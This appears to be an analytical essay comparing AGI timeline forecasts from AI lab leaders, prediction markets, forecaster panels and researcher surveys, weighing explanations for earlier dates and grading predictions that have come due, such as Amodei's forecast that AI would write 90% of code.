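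In 2020 the median forecast on the main Metaculus question was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. By the beginning of 2025 it was 2031, almost forty years earlier, and in February 2026 it was 2033. The shift between 2020 and 2025 is far larger than any lab leader's and three times the researchers' thirteen-year shift, though it also covers a longer period.

These two readings can't show whether ChatGPT caused the fall from 2070 to 2031, though the fall is often attributed to it. The first is from more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the second is from after GPT-4 and o1. Comparing both with the median for late November 2022, on the question's history graph, would show how much of the fall came before ChatGPT. A reading from spring 2023, just after GPT-4, would also help.

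In January 2025, when the Metaculus median was 2031, Hassabis said 2028 to 2030 and Altman said "probably" by January 2029. The difference was one to three years, and the robotics condition might account for all of it. A year later, Hassabis's range was 2031 to 2036, which included the Metaculus median of 2033. Both forecasts had changed direction during 2025 and moved later. This suggests that Hassabis's views were not unusual among people who follow AI closely.

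### Comparing the groups at 25%

The 80,000 Hours review compares five groups using the year by which each sees a 25% chance of AGI. The table below adds how far away that year was when each group answered.

| Group | 25% chance by | When they answered | Years remaining | What they were forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | 2026 | January 2025 | 1–2 | AGI, definition unclear |
| Metaculus | 2027 | January 2025 | 2–3 | General AI, including robotics |
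| Samotsvety | About 2029 | 2023 | About 6 | Same as Metaculus |
| AI researchers | About 2032 | October 2023 | 8–9 | HLMI |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 2022 | About 25 | Same as Metaculus |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The 33 superforecasters in the last row took part in a forecasting tournament in 2022. Samotsvety is a smaller team of very successful forecasters who have studied AI in more depth.

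The leaders' date in the second column is 21 years earlier than the superforecasters', but part of that gap may come from when each group answered. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and the leaders answered more than two years after. Samotsvety and the AI researchers both moved their dates earlier over that period, and the superforecasters might well have done the same. The researchers' 2032 date was also given after their forecast had moved thirteen years earlier. In 2022, they gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, so their 25% date was somewhere in between, perhaps not far from the superforecasters' 2047.

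Differences in when people were asked are unlikely to fully explain why the groups' forecasts differ. In the same 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while five AI specialists answering the same question over the same months gave 46%. This suggests that AI specialists and general forecasters disagreed, though five people are too few to represent a field.

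Only the leaders' and Metaculus forecasts were made in the same month, and they differ by one year. This is the safest comparison in the table on timing, but the leaders' 25% date is the reviewer's own inference. The Metaculus forecasters chose to answer a question about AGI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. Samotsvety has the same problem. From top to bottom, the table runs roughly from people who have staked their careers on AI to people with no special interest in it, and it can't show whether the first group knows more or is just more hopeful.

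### Whether the gap has narrowed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids several of these difficulties by asking different groups the same questions at the same time. Its monthly surveys include computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median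 date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. They put a quarter of that 80% before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065, which implies overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% after 2050, in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as if one person had given them all.

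For the superforecasters, the same arithmetic gives a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the 2022 group's 25%. Superforecasters have probably shortened their timelines, but part of the difference must come from the definition, since the 2022 question required robotics and LEAP's does not.

The experts still expect AGI much later than the leaders do. In June 2026, a month after the survey closed, Hassabis predicted AGI in three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. That is about two decades before the experts' 2050 and even longer before 2057. His definition can't explain the gap, because it requires more than LEAP's does, including physical intelligence. The question's form might explain a little of it. Panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question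 before. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its first report after the blogger titotal showed that it had presented guesses about the panel's future opinions as ordinary probabilities.

LEAP shows how the experts' view of AI's importance has changed, but not how far their AGI dates have moved. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scate where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved slightly towards the leaders' view, and the superforecasters moved closer to the experts.

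In an Anthropic survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This is a cleaner comparison of people inside and outside a leading lab because both groups considered the same achievement and deadline, so differing definitions can't explain the 52-point gap. However, the outsiders were members of the public rather than AI experts, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join Anthropic.

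Forecasters who specialize in AI have come closest to the leaders' dates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. Reaching this milestone means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This is a narrower achievement than AGI, so the date isn't directly comparable with Hassabis's 2028 to 2029. As recently as January, Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, had put AGI itself at 2035, later than most of the lab leaders were predicting.

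## Judging what the earlier dates are evidence of

A lab leader's move to an earlier date is evidence about AI only if developments in AI caused it. Leaders who had seen stronger models might well bring their dates forward. Leaders might also do so to attract money, out of a habit of saying "a few years", or because they had come to mean something easier by AGI. All of these explanations can be partly true, and they may fit some leaders better than others.

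### Inside information

Lab leaders see new models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Anthropic had a version of Claude just before ChatGPT came out and held it back for roughly six months, Amodei says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Leaders may therefore change their forecasts before the public sees the model that prompted the change, so matching those changes to release dates is risky.

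If inside information drove the dates, leaders should change their minds while a model is still private, and people who see the same models should move their dates together. Altman's remarks in 2026 fit the first expectation. In an interview that also covered OpenAI's next big model, he said he had not thought a year earlier that superintelligence was on a short-term path, but that now "it may happen". Marcus (2026) quotes the remark as an example of hype in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Altman's change of tone in 2023 fits less well, because he was still treating superintelligence as a long-term matter that February, when OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for six months. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company, but only Hassabis moved his date, which counts against the second expectation.

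Some people without inside access also predicted early dates. The research group Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast AI progress during 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were much less accurate on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Inside knowledge may help most with revenue, because company heads can watch their own sales grow.

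### Money and recruitment

A company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire more easily. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025), an article for the news agency AFP, reported that many researchers saw the leaders' claims as marketing. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said the companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought the companies' warnings about danger served the same purpose, by suggesting that only those companies could be trusted to run the technology.

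*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this suspicion into a theory. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints, from "deep hype", a promise to transform civilization at some vague later time. Nobody can check that promise now, so the investment continues. On this account, shifting AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures" and the wish to stay ahead. The paper supports that claim with a list of dates from Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but does not match them to funding rounds. The list mostly shows that the four disagreed, and Legg, who is listed first, had kept the same date throughout.

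Incentives should push dates earlier when a company needs money, and should rarely push them later. Altman's first AGI dates fit this pattern, since they came three months before OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. But they also came a month after OpenAI announced o3, which may also explain them. Hassabis's forecasts fit the pattern badly. He has less need to court outside investors because Google owns his company, yet he made the largest move of the five and then lengthened his forecast in January 2026.

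The usual reply to the incentive argument is that groups with nothing to sell also moved their dates earlier. AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters moved theirs by more years than any lab leader did. These groups may have taken some of their optimism from the leaders, but the researchers, at least, were not simply repeating the companies' views. In a survey that Barfield cites, more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

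The reply is good evidence that incentives did not cause the whole shift, but it doesn't explain why the leaders' dates are still earlier than most other people's. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. In that case the leaders could be sincere and still be a biased sample. Their public statements can't show how much of the gap comes from optimism and how much from salesmanship.

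### A horizon that moves with the calendar

Axios pointed out in February 2025 that "just a few years" is a convenient forecast. It is close enough to be exciting, and most people will have forgotten it by the time those years have passed, so the speaker can make it again. Critics of Amodei noticed that he gave "two to three years" in August 2023 and again in January 2025. They compared him with Musk, who has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

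With a rolling horizon, the predicted number of years remaining should stay the same whatever new models can do. Musk's AI forecasts come close to this. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026, in a post that Marcus quotes, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". Over about 29 months, his predicted date had moved by two years, to the end of 2027. Marcus thinks Musk keeps making such predictions because they raise his companies' stock prices, and says Musk ignored two offers of a million-dollar bet.

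The charge is weaker against Amodei, whose 2023 forecast was for a much less capable system. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that Nobel-level models were two, three or "maybe four years" away. By January 2026 his estimate had fallen to one to two years, as it should if he was keeping to a date. A better test will come in January 2028, when that range ends.

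### A lower bar

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build "AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The qualification suggests that he was claiming only an older standard, and that a newer and harder one exists, perhaps superintelligence. A leader who adopts an easier definition of AGI can give an earlier date without expecting faster progress. Altman did not say which traditional definition he meant, but the one in OpenAI's charter is still demanding.

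Easier definitions don't explain the whole shift. AI Impacts defined HLMI the same way in 2022 and 2023, but the researchers' predicted date still moved thirteen years earlier. Amodei and Hassabis made their definitions harder to meet.

Definitions matter most for Legg's and Altman's forecasts. Legg may have kept his 2028 date only by switching his prediction to minimal AGI. Altman forecast AGI by December 2026, but OpenAI itself would apparently decide whether that forecast had come true.

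### Predictions that have come due

The leaders have also made short-range predictions that we can already check. Two attempts to score them seem to reach opposite conclusions.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions. By September 4, 2026, it had settled five and marked four as missed. Three of the misses belong to lab leaders:

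- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
- Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.

The fourth miss was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The one success was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

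Altman's prediction was more careful than its label. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, quotes him as saying that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and materially change companies' output. Because he said "may", the prediction strictly could not be proved wrong. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was less guarded and said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT began doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. According to 80,000 Hours, the reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding that year, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks like booking a flight. Agents were making real progress in programming, so the prediction failed mainly as a claim about work in general.

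Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and published his results in October 2026. He found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance too slowly, with superforecasters and the public the furthest off. The company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and they were off by only a little. The progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Some of the outsiders' errors were very large. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI also spread through work faster than outsiders had forecast. Most forecasters expected it to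 assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, although the agents Altman had predicted did not change most companies' output that year.

The two scorecards differ because the Ledger scores whether a prediction met its deadline, while Todd scores how late the event was. If a leader says six months and the event happens after twelve, the Ledger records a miss and Todd records a forecast that was six months too early. Someone who had said ten years would have been much further off, but would not have missed a deadline. A collection consisting mostly of predictions that something will happen by a certain date therefore counts optimists' errors but leaves out most pessimists' errors.

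Measuring lateness also has a weakness, because no one can say how late a prediction was until it comes true. Todd's rule could make the leaders look more accurate than they were if some of their predictions never come true. Todd also took part in the debate he is scoring. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, he marks several of his own forecasts as too slow.

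In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use a third method, estimating the pace of progress. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the expected pace, an event forecast to be 12 months away takes 16 months. This agrees with Todd's general finding that early forecasts were better described as too soon than as baseless.

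### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which set a deadline of September 10. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

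He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant code everywhere, the prediction clearly failed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic. The article misstated the prediction as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which is easier to meet.

Amodei missed the deadline even if only Anthropic's code is counted. In an interview that autumn with Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in October 2025 that the figure was nearer 50% for merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase. It might have been close to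 90% if one counted every useful script, including those used once and thrown away. Redwood was more troubled by the lack of a clear correction than by the missed deadline, since Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right. This is some of the most direct evidence for the incentive explanation, although it concerns how he reported a result, not how he arrived at a forecast.

Anthropic later published its own figures, beginning with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

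| Date | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions | Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 |

Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the prediction. That is two to three times the six months Amodei had allowed, at the slow end of Todd's range. Redwood Research, which was skeptical of the prediction, had expected 9 to 15 months, which was closer but perhaps still slightly early. In early 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the prediction had already come true at Anthropic, but the company's own figure for May makes that doubtful.

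Being a year late is a fairly good result for a forecast of such rapid change, since the share had been in the low single digits only weeks before Amodei spoke. The technology blogger John Gruber had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it a year later. But in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei, though not exactly right, was wrong mainly because he had put it too simply.

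### How far success with code supports an AGI date

Amodei foresaw a large change in coding that many people doubted. This only partly supports his date for powerful AI, because writing most of the code is a much smaller achievement than doing most of the work.

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests several reasons, including that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, and that much of the new code may be low-value code that nobody would have written before. METR also cites Anthropic's system card for its Mythos model, which put the overall speed-up of the company's research and development "well short of" double. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links Amodei's prediction to a study,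 reported in October 2026, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review it fast enough.

Amodei now calls 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the next steps are for AI to write all the code, then to do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems and testing features, and then to do all of them. Demand for engineers might fall by 90% only after that. These steps could take years. In October 2025, Redwood Research's median forecast for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032.

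Code is also unusually easy to check because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Amodei expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years, but was a little less sure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. His definition of powerful AI includes such work. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

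Applying Todd's rule to AGI itself would widen Amodei's January 2025 estimate of "two or three years" to between two and nine years, or 2027 to 2034. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and errors may grow differently over several years.

Another reason for caution is that, in the survey Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores matter. Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031, thinks such benchmarks are a fairly good guide to progress towards AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, trusts them less and has argued that AGI is several decades away.
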